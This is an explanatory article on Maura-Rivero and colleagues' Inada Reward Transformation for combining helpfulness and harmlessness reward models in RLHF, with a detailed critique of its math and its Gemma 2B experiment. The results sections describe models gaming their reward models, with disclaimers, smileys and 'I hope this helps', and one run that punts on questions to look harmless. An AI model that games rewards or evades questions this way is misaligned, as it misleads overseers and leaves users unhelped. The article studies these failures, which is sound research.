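# Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero's utility-inspired method for combining reward models

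## Why adding up reward scores can go wrong

The Inada Reward Transformation (IRT) is a method for training a language model against several scores at once. Developers commonly score a model's responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and sometimes other qualities, add the scores, and train the model to raise the total. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) proposed first passing the scores through a curve from economic utility theory, so that a score below some threshold lowers the total more and a gain above it raises the total less. In their experiment, which used another language model as judge, the change made a small model noticeably less harmful and left its helpfulness about the same.

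Maura-Rivero did the work during an internship at Google DeepMind, while he was a PhD student in economics at the London School of Economics. His co-authors were Chirag Nagpal of Google Research and Roma Patel and Francesco Visin of Google DeepMind. The four posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 8 January 2025 and revised it on 25 February. It became a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Essays in Economic Theory and AI* (Maura Rivero, 2025), submitted that August, in which he puts his share of the joint work at 90%. In May 2026 Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) presented it under the same title at the Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop in Paphos, Cyprus. The workshop version reports the same results but adds a discussion of multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of agents with several goals that need not be combined into one number.

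*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, a companion paper by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (January 2025), aggregates the preferences of different people, whereas IRT aggregates different qualities of a single response.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

IRT modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. RLHF turns this model into an assistant in three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, set the pattern.

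The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate those answers. InstructGPT needed only about 10,000 examples.

Developers then train the reward models. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. A separate network, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to score the chosen response above the rejected one. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts. A developer who cares about several qualities can ask annotators about each one, such as which response is more helpful or which is more harmless, and train one reward model on each set of answers.

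In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes responses to another batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each complete response, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization makes high-scoring responses more likely. But the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained hard enough to raise its score will produce bad writing that scores well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point.

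RLHF is now used alongside other methods, such as reinforcement learning on math problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert still considers RLHF the main way to teach style and preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

### What a score means and where training leads

The usual way to get from annotators' choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each response a hidden strength. The chance that one response beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e^r, where the score r can be any number, the rule becomes

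P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Equal scores mean a coin flip, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and leads of two and three points mean 88% and 95%. Training the reward model amounts to choosing scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under this rule.

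A score of this kind has no natural zero. If a reward model added 10 points to every response to a given prompt, its predicted preferences would not change. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) stress this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, an earlier Google paper on the same problem. The shift is harmless in a plain sum because it raises all the totals equally. It matters when someone wants to call a score of −2 low, because that requires a reference point.

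The penalty in the reinforcement learning stage uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let p₀(y|x) be the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, let p(y|x) be the probability under the model in training, and let R(x, y) be the total reward. Training then tries to maximize

average of R(x, y) − λ · KL(p ‖ p₀)

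Here the KL term is the average of log(p/p₀) over the responses that the new model gives, and λ sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution:

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training without a separate reward model, gives the derivation. Dividing the objective by λ and flipping its sign turns the task into minimizing the average of log(p/p₀) − R/λ. This average equals the KL divergence between p and the solution above, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best p is the solution above.

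At its optimum, training reweights each of the starting model's responses by the exponential of its reward divided by the KL weight, which turns small differences in reward into large differences in odds. Maura-Rivero and colleagues set the KL weight to 0.2 in their experiment, so one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against any other by e⁵, or about 148. A real run of finite length only moves toward this optimum, but the formula shows the direction in which training pushes the model and why the choice of R matters a great deal.

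### Linear aggregation and the objections to it

With several reward models, R has to come from somewhere. Linear aggregation is the simplest answer: add the scores, with or without fixed weights.

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

*SPARD* (2026), a paper on adjusting reward weights during training, still describes this practice as the typical approach. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, also find fixed weights to be common.

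Maura-Rivero and colleagues first object that a sum can hide a critically low score behind good ones. In their example, a reward model for political bias might give a news report on an election a terrible score, but a handful of mildly positive scores for other qualities could offset it. They call the sum "insensitive" to very low values, which is slightly too strong, because a one-point drop in any score lowers an unweighted total by one point, however low that score already was. But the sum is not extra sensitive at the bottom of the scale, where most people would want it to be.

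The paper also illustrates the problem with a user in a county jail who asks for common ways to escape. One response recommends an act of mass violence against the people in the building. It scores above the helpfulness threshold because it answers the question, but critically low on harmlessness. The other response expresses sympathy, mentions a much less drastic act and warns that it could cause harm. Its scores are acceptable on both measures. The two responses have the same total score, so a model in training gets no signal to prefer the milder one.

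To put the same situation in numbers, we can compare two responses, A and B, on scales where a barely acceptable response scores 0.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Chance of beating a 0 on helpfulness | Chance of beating a 0 on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 1 | 95% | 12% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 62% |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would find A less harmless than the barely acceptable response about 88 times in 100. B is slightly better than that response in both helpfulness and harmlessness. A and B have the same total score, so under the KL-regularized optimum, training doesn't change their relative odds. If the starting model was ten times as likely to write A as B, the trained model will be too. A small increase in A's helpfulness, from 3 to 3.2, makes training favor A and multiplies its odds against B by 2.7 when λ is 0.2. Adding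 scores also sets no lower limit on harmlessness, since a response with 6 for helpfulness and −5 for harmlessness also totals 1.

Wang and colleagues had constructed a similar tie the year before, and their example makes the cause easier to see. One response beats a reference answer 90% of the time on each of two qualities. Another wins only 45% of the time on one quality but 99% on the other. A Bradley-Terry score is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying odds. The balanced response has odds of 9 on each quality, which multiply to 81. The lopsided one has odds of 9/11 and 99, which also multiply to 81. The two responses therefore get the same total score, although someone who wants responses that are good in both respects should prefer the balanced one.

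The other objection of Maura-Rivero and colleagues is that a plain sum rewards a gain in an already satisfactory score as much as an equal gain in a poor one. Raising A from 3 to 4 on helpfulness adds one point, and so does raising it from −2 to −1 on harmlessness, although only the second change addresses a problem. Training effort can then go into improving what was already satisfactory.

Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference. But training on the raw scores with a KL weight of 1 multiplies the better response's relative probability by ten, and with a KL weight of 0.2 the factor is about 100,000. They add that a learned reward model probably cannot reliably tell two such responses apart, in which case much of this increase is due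 to noise. That seems worse than wasted effort, because training on noise in one score can lower the others.

According to Yuan and colleagues, optimization pressure tends to favor whichever qualities are easiest to improve or get the most frequent reward signal. These are not necessarily the qualities that most need improvement.

Both objections arise because the slope of a sum is constant, so a point of helpfulness trades against a point of harmlessness at the same rate everywhere on the scale. Changing the weights changes the rate, but the new rate is also the same everywhere. If harmlessness counts double, A drops to −1 and B rises to 1.5. However, a response with 5.5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness now ties with B, and it is as harmful as A. With a heavier weight on harmlessness, a harmful response needs a higher helpfulness score to tie, but every small gain in harmlessness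 also becomes more valuable, including gains that nobody needs.

An unweighted sum still favors some qualities over others. Under Bradley-Terry, two responses score about 2.9 points apart if 95% of annotators prefer the same one, and about 0.85 points apart if 70% do. Scores for a quality that annotators judge consistently therefore tend to vary more and dominate the total, whether or not that quality matters more.

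Adding the scores would be right if they all measured value in a common unit and each unit were worth the same at any level. A and B would then be equally good, as their tied totals suggest. Bradley-Terry scores may not meet these conditions, because they reflect how predictably annotators choose one response over another rather than how much better it is. Maura Rivero makes a related point in his thesis: the scale of the scores depends on the data and on the training of the reward model, and the scores cannot be read directly as utilities in the economist's sense. This weakens the case for a plain sum. It also makes it harder to justify replacing the sum with a curve from economics, because that curve was designed for amounts of a good, such as bread, that have a real zero.

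## The economic argument and the formula

A utility function assigns each amount of a good a number for how well off that amount leaves a person. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' example, a loaf of bread is worth a great deal to someone who is starving and almost nothing to someone who already has fifty loaves. Economists call the value of one more unit its marginal utility, and say it diminishes when each further unit adds less than the one before. The argument for IRT is that reward scores should work the same way. A point of harmlessness should count for a lot when a response is dangerous and for little when it is already safe.

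### The Inada conditions

The Inada conditions make this idea precise. For the utility u(x) of x units of bread, they are:

1. u′(x) > 0. More bread always adds some utility.
2. u″(x) < 0. Each further piece adds less than the last.
3. u′(x) → 0 as x → ∞. With unlimited bread, another piece adds nothing.
4. u′(x) → ∞ as x → 0. With no bread at all, the first crumb has enormous value.

These conditions come from the theory of economic growth. Ken-Ichi Inada set them out in 1963, in a comment on Hirofumi Uzawa's two-sector model of an economy. Growth theorists usually apply them to production, where x is the stock of machines and u(x) is output. The fourth condition makes a new machine extremely productive when machines are very scarce, so the economy invests and doesn't run down to nothing. When machines are plentiful, the third condition makes another one nearly useless, so the economy can't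 grow forever just by adding more. Between these extremes, it settles at a steady level.

Economists adopted the two limit conditions largely because they make models behave well, not because they were measured from how people value bread. Diminishing marginal utility has older support. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli used a logarithmic utility of money to explain why people would pay little to enter a lottery whose average prize is infinite.

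### CRRA utility and why it needs changing

Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility is a standard family of curves that meets all four conditions. For an amount C of a good,

U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) if γ ≥ 0 and γ ≠ 1

U(C) = ln(C) if γ = 1

At γ = 1 the first line would give zero divided by zero, but its value approaches ln(C) as γ approaches 1. The slope of the curve is C^(−γ) in both cases. For any γ above zero, the slope is positive and falls steadily as C increases, from arbitrarily large values near C = 0 towards zero at very large C. At γ = 0 the slope is always 1, so the curve is a straight line.

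The name refers to gambles. An even chance of one loaf or four averages 2.5 loaves. Someone with γ = 0 values this gamble at its average, while someone with γ = 1 values it the same as two loaves for certain. The second person would value an even chance of ten or forty loaves at twenty, the same proportion of the average. A higher γ means a larger discount for risk. Maura Rivero reports typical estimates of 0.3 to 0.5 for people, although other methods give values somewhat above 1.

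This curve can't be applied directly to reward scores because a Bradley-Terry score can be negative. At γ = 1 the formula takes a logarithm, which is undefined for negative numbers. With γ = 2 it turns a score of −2 into 1.5, which is higher than its result for any positive score. The paper gives a different reason for changing the curve, which is that CRRA utility has a built-in reference point, whereas a developer needs to choose a threshold for each reward model. The paper also says that CRRA utility falls quickly toward −∞ at low values, but this is true only if γ is at least 1. With γ = 0.5, the utility of having nothing is −2.

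### The Inada Reward Transformation

IRT keeps the CRRA curve above a threshold τ and replaces it with a straight line below:

IRT(r) = β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ

The added 1 keeps the transformed score continuous at the threshold. CRRA utility is zero at C = 1 for every γ, so both pieces of the formula equal zero there.

The threshold τ is the lowest score that the developer considers satisfactory. Raising it lowers the transformed score. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.41 if τ is 0, but −1 if τ is 1. The penalty factor β is the slope below the threshold, so each point of shortfall lowers the transformed score by β. Above the threshold, γ controls how fast further gains lose value. The slope starts at 1 for every γ. Four points above the threshold, it is still 1 if γ = 0, but 0.2 if γ = 1 and 0.04 if γ = 2. Setting β = 1, γ = 0 and τ = 0 returns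 the original score, so a plain sum is a special case of the method.

A developer can transform every score before adding, which the paper calls Full IRT, or only some of them, which it calls Partial IRT. The settings may differ from one score to another. The main experiment used Partial IRT on harmlessness, with the total

R = helpfulness + IRT(harmlessness)

and with β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, which a search over a few values had selected. Harmlessness scores below zero therefore count double, and a positive score r becomes ln(r + 1). The reason for leaving helpfulness alone was to discourage harmful responses strongly while keeping the original helpfulness signal. In his thesis Maura Rivero recommends choosing between Partial and Full IRT by trial on held-out data.

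### What happens to the tied responses

Responses A and B from the earlier comparison each totaled 1, although A was clearly harmful and B was acceptable in both respects. Response C, added here, also totals 1. It is very harmless but not much use, because it avoids the question with disclaimers, a habit called punting. The totals in the table and the other worked scores in the rest of this section come from the formula with β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, not from experiments.

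| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Harmlessness counted double | Partial IRT | Full IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2.61 |
| B (acceptable) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| C (punting) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

Partial IRT scores B 1.91 points higher than A. With the experiment's KL weight of 0.2, that gap makes the theoretically optimal model's odds of writing B rather than A about 14,000 times the starting model's. If the starting model was ten times as likely to write A as B, the optimal model would be about 1,400 times as likely to write B as A.

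But simply counting harmlessness double also breaks this tie, and by a wider margin. Both rules treat A identically because they give the same value to every harmlessness score below the threshold. Above it, Partial IRT gives less credit, so a harmful response needs slightly less helpfulness to tie with B. With a harmlessness score of −2, it needs a helpfulness score of 4.9 under Partial IRT, rather than 5.5 under the double weight.

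The double weight ranks response C first, while Partial IRT ranks B first. Partial IRT's curve punishes harmful responses as heavily as the double weight does, but it gives little reward for extra caution.

Economists would describe the difference as a changing exchange rate. Under Partial IRT, one more point of harmlessness is worth 2 points of helpfulness when the response's harmlessness score is below the threshold. It is worth 1 point just above the threshold, 0.5 at a harmlessness score of 1, and 0.2 at a score of 4.

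Full IRT makes the rate depend on helpfulness as well. For a response like A, whose helpfulness is already 3, one point of harmlessness is worth about 8 points of helpfulness at the margin. Above both thresholds, Full IRT also favors balanced scores, because adding logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product, and a product of factors with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Scores of 2 and 2 give 2.20, compared with 1.61 for scores of 4 and 0.

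### How much of the economics survives

IRT is named after the Inada conditions but doesn't satisfy all of them. Its slope is positive everywhere, provided β is positive, and falls toward zero at high scores. Below the threshold, however, the slope is always β, whereas the second condition requires it to rise as the score falls and the fourth requires it to grow without limit. With β = 2, a drop from −10 to −11 lowers the transformed score by 2 points, the same as a drop from −1 to −2. The paper's first criticism of a plain sum is that it gives no special weight to critically low scores. IRT does distinguish unsatisfactory scores from satisfactory ones, but the same criticism applies to it below the threshold.

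Other curves could satisfy the Inada conditions. The slope of −e^(−r), for example, is always positive, falls toward zero as scores rise, and grows without limit as they fall. But a single response with a score of −10 would count for about −22,000 and could outweigh everything else in a batch of training examples. A straight line is much safer in this respect, and Maura Rivero describes IRT as a compromise between strict control of the worst case and stable optimization. That is a sensible engineering reason for the lower branch, but it doesn't follow from the Inada conditions.

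The kink at the threshold looks more like loss aversion, the finding that people mind losing an amount more than they enjoy gaining it. The paper mentions loss aversion only in passing, as one of the phenomena that behavioral economists study. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 people to value hypothetical gambles for money. For an even chance of losing $25, the median participant wanted a possible gain of $61, and for an even chance of losing $100, a possible gain of $202. This fits a curve whose slope changes abruptly at zero, by a factor of about two. The value function that they fitted has the form

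v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

where the numbers are medians across participants. With β = 2, the slope of IRT also halves as the score rises past the threshold. The match is probably a coincidence, because the researchers picked β from a handful of candidates according to how well the trained models did.

Away from the kink, the IRT and prospect theory curves differ. Tversky and Kahneman found that people become less sensitive to further losses as losses grow. In their formula, going from a loss of 1 to a loss of 2 lowers value by about 1.9, while going from 10 to 11 lowers it by about 1.5. With an Inada curve, each further unit of loss would lower value by more than the last. IRT falls between the two theories, with each unit lowering value by 2. For gains, the human curve is nearly straight. Its slope falls from 0.88 at a gain of 1 to about 0.75 at a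 gain of 4, whereas the slope of IRT falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Even a close match would have given a reward designer little guidance on how a model should choose, because prospect theory describes how people actually choose.

The curve has no derivative at the kink, but Maura Rivero gives two reasons why this isn't a problem for training. Scores almost never land exactly on the threshold, and this kind of reinforcement learning never differentiates the reward. It treats the reward as a number and differentiates the probability that the model gave to the response. The second reason is enough by itself, but neither explains why the value of a point should halve at τ. Maura Rivero justifies that choice by pointing to applications in which meeting a minimum standard matters most and exceeding it matters little.

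Partial IRT does not enforce such a minimum. A response with 10 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness totals 2, well ahead of B, because untransformed helpfulness can grow enough to offset the penalty. Under Full IRT the penalty is still 8 points, but the helpfulness term is logarithmic, so a response would need a helpfulness score of about 2,980 to cancel it. No reward model is likely to produce such a score, so Full IRT comes close to enforcing a minimum when there are only two scores.

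The method is less protective when it combines many scores, because several mildly positive scores can still outweigh a very low one. In a plain sum, eight scores of 0.5 cancel a −4, while under Full IRT it takes 20. Under Partial IRT, which the researchers chose for their main experiment, one very high helpfulness score is enough to cancel it.

### The arbitrary zero point

The threshold poses a more basic difficulty because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change how a plain sum ranks the responses, but any non-linear transformation is sensitive to it, as Wang and colleagues point out.

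With IRT, the constant can determine which response wins. Suppose the harmlessness model had shifted all its scores for the prompt behind A and B by 3 points, up or down. It would still predict that 92% of annotators find B less harmful than A, and the two responses would still tie under the plain sum.

| Shift in harmlessness scores | A's harmlessness | B's harmlessness | A's total, Partial IRT | B's total, Partial IRT |
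|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5 | −2.5 | −7 | −4.5 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.91 |
| +3 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.69 | 2.00 |

After an upward shift of 3, both responses count as satisfactory, the logarithm shrinks B's advantage in harmlessness, and the harmful response, A, ranks first. Full IRT also ranks A first, narrowly, by 2.08 to 1.91. Partial IRT simply gives harmlessness double weight if a shift moves every response below the threshold, but a shift that moves them all far above it does the opposite of what the method is meant to do, because harmlessness then barely matters.

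The best recent evidence suggests that such shifts are not small in practice. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied six openly available reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On one set of rated responses, 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. For human ratings of the same responses, the share was about zero. For five of the six models, a fixed cutoff that kept the top 30% of responses in one half of a dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in a different dataset. A cutoff that separates good responses from bad ones on one collection of prompts may therefore be much too lenient on another.

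The raw level of a score does carry some information, however. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimated average for each prompt and then picked the highest-scoring responses across all prompts, the selected responses were less helpful for all six models. They were selecting data, whereas reinforcement learning mostly compares responses to the same prompt, so the same loss may not occur there. Their results also concern helpfulness, and harmlessness scores could behave differently. Still, the findings make it hard to assume that a score of zero means the same thing for every prompt.

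Maura Rivero largely concedes the point in his thesis. In economics, γ = 1 describes a specific attitude to risk and willingness to shift spending between years. IRT instead applies the curve to reward scores, he writes, so γ and τ are tuning parameters with no economic meaning. He calls the choice of τ = 0 "not intrinsically meaningful" and attributes it to a limited search.

The formula also supports this reading of γ. In CRRA, relative risk aversion is constant with respect to C, which IRT sets to r − τ + 1. Because of this shift, it is not constant with respect to the score r. With γ = 1 and τ = 0, for example, it is r/(r + 1), which rises from 0 at the threshold to 0.8 at a score of 4.

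In the thesis, Maura Rivero also writes that a fixed threshold becomes unreliable for topics or languages that are rare in the training data. His main example is an offensive prompt that lowers the harmlessness score of every response, so that even a safe answer falls below the threshold and learning on harmful questions becomes unstable. A penalty shared by all responses to a prompt would cancel out at the theoretical optimum, but it can still disrupt a real training run. He proposes letting the threshold τ depend on the prompt, or subtracting a baseline for each prompt before applying the curve.

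These concessions weaken the claim that economic theory justifies the particular curve, but not the more general idea that a point of reward should be worth more below some acceptable level than above it. Economics can't determine where that level lies on a reward model's scale or how steep the penalty should be, so the settings have to be judged by how well they work in training.

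## The training experiment and its results

To test IRT, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained two copies of the same small language model. One learned from the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, and the other learned from the same sum with the harmlessness score transformed by IRT. The IRT model was more harmless, but other runs in the paper's appendix cast doubt on how much of that gain came from the transformation.

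### Design

The small model was Gemma 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers started from a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and they also built both reward models from that version.

The researchers used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection of conversations between crowdworkers and a 52-billion-parameter model. Each entry contains two candidates for the model's last response and a crowdworker's choice between them. In the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked for help or advice and chose the more helpful response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful one. Each part has about 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The researchers set aside 2,000 training examples from each part for validation and trained the reward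 models on half of the rest.

The prompts for reinforcement learning came only from the other half of the helpfulness data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the dataset, found that the helpfulness part covers topics such as cooking, history and holidays, while slurs and crime are common in the harmlessness part. The harmlessness test therefore measured whether behaviour learned mostly on ordinary questions carried over to hostile ones.

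The model was trained with REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. In the version that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes for language models, a second network predicts each response's reward in advance, which is called the value estimate. Training then makes a response more likely if its reward exceeds the prediction and less likely if it falls short. The experiment ran for 20,000 steps with 32 responses per step, for a total of 640,000 responses, or about 34 for each available prompt.

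The judge, or autorater, was Gemma 2 27B, a larger Google model. It received a prompt with one response from each model, wrote a one-sentence comparison and chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first response being "significantly more" helpful or harmless to the second being so. The researchers reduced these verdicts to wins, ties and losses. They used about 2,000 test prompts for helpfulness and about 2,000 for harmlessness, each set drawn from the matching part of the dataset.

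The team trained a model for each of 24 combinations of IRT settings (β of 1, 2 or 3, γ of 0 or 1, and τ of −10, −1, 0 or 5) and chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, which had the highest average of the two win rates on validation data. According to Maura-Rivero, they picked the candidate values after watching the first few training steps of early experiments. The appendix also lists 18 runs that transform helpfulness instead.

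### The main result

The win rate is wins divided by wins plus losses, so it leaves out ties. The preference rate counts each tie as half a win and divides by the total number of comparisons. The percentages in the middle columns below are calculated from the published win rates and tie rates.

| Quality | Win rate | IRT model better | Tie | Plain-sum model better | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
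| Harmlessness | 0.75 | 34% | 55% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 0.52 | 42% | 19% | 39% | 0.52 |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues overstate the harmlessness result when they write that the autorater prefers the IRT model 75% of the time. The autorater preferred it in about 34% of comparisons, and 75% is the IRT model's share of wins when ties are excluded. They understate the helpfulness result when they write that the autorater rated the IRT model equal or higher 52% of the time. The correct figure is about 61%, because 19% of the comparisons were ties.

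The harmlessness gain is still large for this pair of models, with three wins for every loss and a preference rate more than ten standard errors above an even split. The helpfulness preference rate is only one to two standard errors above an even split, too little to support the abstract's description of the IRT models as more helpful.

The judge's instructions may have inflated the number of ties. The harmlessness instructions ended with a sample answer that declared a tie, and language models often imitate the examples in their instructions. The helpfulness instructions also end with a sample tie in the workshop version of the paper, but they have no sample answer in the earlier versions. If the earlier versions are accurate, the sample could explain part of the gap between 55% ties on harmlessness and 19% on helpfulness.

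### Sample responses and reward hacking

One test prompt came from someone whose young child was struggling to read and who asked whether picture books were the best way to start. The plain-sum model agreed, suggested moving on to "actual books" later, said twice that it was glad to help or hoped it had, and added a smiley. After some stray formatting tags, it explained that it was an AI language model and not a professional psychologist or teacher. The IRT model also recommended picture books, but gave reasons and named two, *Guess How Much I Love You* and *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?*

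Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute the plain-sum model's habits to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its responses. They think the disclaimers raised the harmlessness score, while the smileys and phrases such as "I hope this helps!" raised the helpfulness score.

The training data make this plausible. Chehbouni and colleagues examined about 4,200 responses that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. Of these, 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. Another 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative, and only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations. A reward model trained on such choices could easily learn to give high scores to non-answers. IRT should discourage such reward hacking because its logarithm gives little extra reward for a harmlessness score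 that is already high.

The six published pairs of sample responses can't be typical. The IRT model's response is clearly more useful in most of them, and if that were the usual pattern, its helpfulness win rate would be far above 0.52. All six prompts are ordinary questions, so none of the samples shows IRT preventing a harmful response, which is where the measured gain was. In one pair, the IRT model was overconfident. It said that the actress Suzanne Somers played Cindy in the sitcom *Three's Company*, but she played Chrissy. The plain-sum model said it didn't know much about her.

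### Changing the slope and the curve

The researchers tested which part of IRT mattered by removing the steeper slope below the threshold (β = 1) and the curve above it (γ = 0), one at a time. The table also includes two runs with a steeper penalty from the parameter search. All five runs use τ = 0.

| γ | β | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness preference rate | Helpfulness preference rate |
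|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (chosen) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With β = 1, the model was much less helpful than the plain-sum model, winning about 4% of helpfulness comparisons and losing about 51%. After reading its responses, the researchers attributed this to very pronounced punting, or avoiding the question. On harmlessness, it won about 16% of comparisons, lost about 2% and tied 82%. Its harmlessness win rate of 0.88 leaves out those ties.

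The formula does not easily explain this result. With β = 1 and γ = 1, a point of harmlessness adds as much reward as in the plain sum when the harmlessness score is below the threshold, and less when it is above. Punting should therefore receive less reward. At the KL-regularized optimum, this setting lowers the odds of responses with high harmlessness scores compared with the plain-sum optimum, but the trained model moved in the opposite direction.

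Removing the curve from IRT did little harm. With γ = 0, IRT is two straight lines that meet at the threshold, and the average of the two preference rates was 0.58, slightly above the chosen setting's 0.565. The researchers chose settings by average win rate, but the two runs with the highest average preference rate on validation data both had γ = 0. The chosen setting did have the highest harmlessness preference rate of all 24. The case for the logarithm, the part of IRT that comes most directly from economics, therefore depends on how one weighs ties and the two qualities. Maura-Rivero suspects that most of the gains came from the slope below the threshold.

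However, making that slope steeper did not steadily reduce harm. With γ = 1, the harmlessness win rate fell from 0.88 to 0.75 to 0.59 as β rose from 1 to 3. With γ = 0 and β = 3, the autorater judged the model more harmful than the plain-sum model in about 52% of comparisons and less harmful in 17%. Tripling the penalty's slope should have made responses with low harmlessness scores rarer.

One possible explanation is that the model learned to exploit the harmlessness reward model, and a larger penalty increased the gain in reward from doing so. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports a similar case with a different reward model, also based on Gemma 2B. Training against it raised its scores more than training against the other reward models raised theirs, but the responses did not improve correspondingly because the reward model was inaccurate. Maura-Rivero and colleagues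 do not publish the scores that the harmlessness reward model gave to the trained models' responses. If those scores rose while the autorater's verdicts got worse, exploitation would be the likely cause. Training on ordinary questions but testing on hostile ones could also have contributed, as could chance differences between training runs.

### Runs that should have matched the plain sum

The paper's tables allow a rough check on chance, although the paper does not discuss it. When γ = 0 and β = 1, both pieces of the IRT formula reduce to r − τ, so the total reward is the plain sum plus a constant. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that this kind of change preserves the ranking of behaviors by expected reward. The constant also cancels out of the KL-regularized optimum.

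Five of the runs in the appendix have this form. In theory, each should have produced a model about as good as the plain-sum model, with win rates near 0.5.

| Constant added to the plain sum | Score and threshold used | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness preference rate | Helpfulness preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Harmlessness, τ = 5 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
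| +1 | Harmlessness, τ = −1 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| +3 | Helpfulness, τ = −3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| +5 | Helpfulness, τ = −5 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| +10 | Harmlessness, τ = −10 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| (Chosen IRT setting) | Harmlessness, τ = 0 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Adding 3 points to every reward, which is no real transformation, produced the same win rates as the chosen IRT setting, 0.75 and 0.52. The two runs also matched on validation data, at 0.77 and 0.51. They tied for first among all 42 runs on the measure the researchers used to select their settings.

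Large variation between training runs would explain these results. The preference rates in the five runs have a standard deviation of about 0.05 for each quality, five times the published standard error of 0.01. That standard error covers only the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts, not how much the models would differ if the researchers trained them again. The validation results support this explanation. Excluding runs that were almost all ties, no model's win rate differed by more than 0.04 between validation and test data, so most of the variation must come from training.

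Another possibility is that the plain-sum model was an unusually weak run. All five of the supposedly equivalent models beat it on helpfulness, and three beat it on harmlessness. The researchers compared every other model in the paper with this one, so a weak run would make all of them look better than they should.

A constant added to the reward can still affect training in practice. The value estimate is inaccurate until it has learned the constant. If the constant is large and positive, almost every response scores above its prediction until then and becomes more likely, whatever its quality. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that a constant doesn't change the average update in standard REINFORCE but does affect how noisy the updates are. If training uses responses from an older version of the model, the constant can change the average update too. It could also matter if the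 software limited rewards to a fixed range, or gave a fixed reward to responses that reached a maximum length. A length limit may have applied, since some of the published samples break off in mid-sentence.

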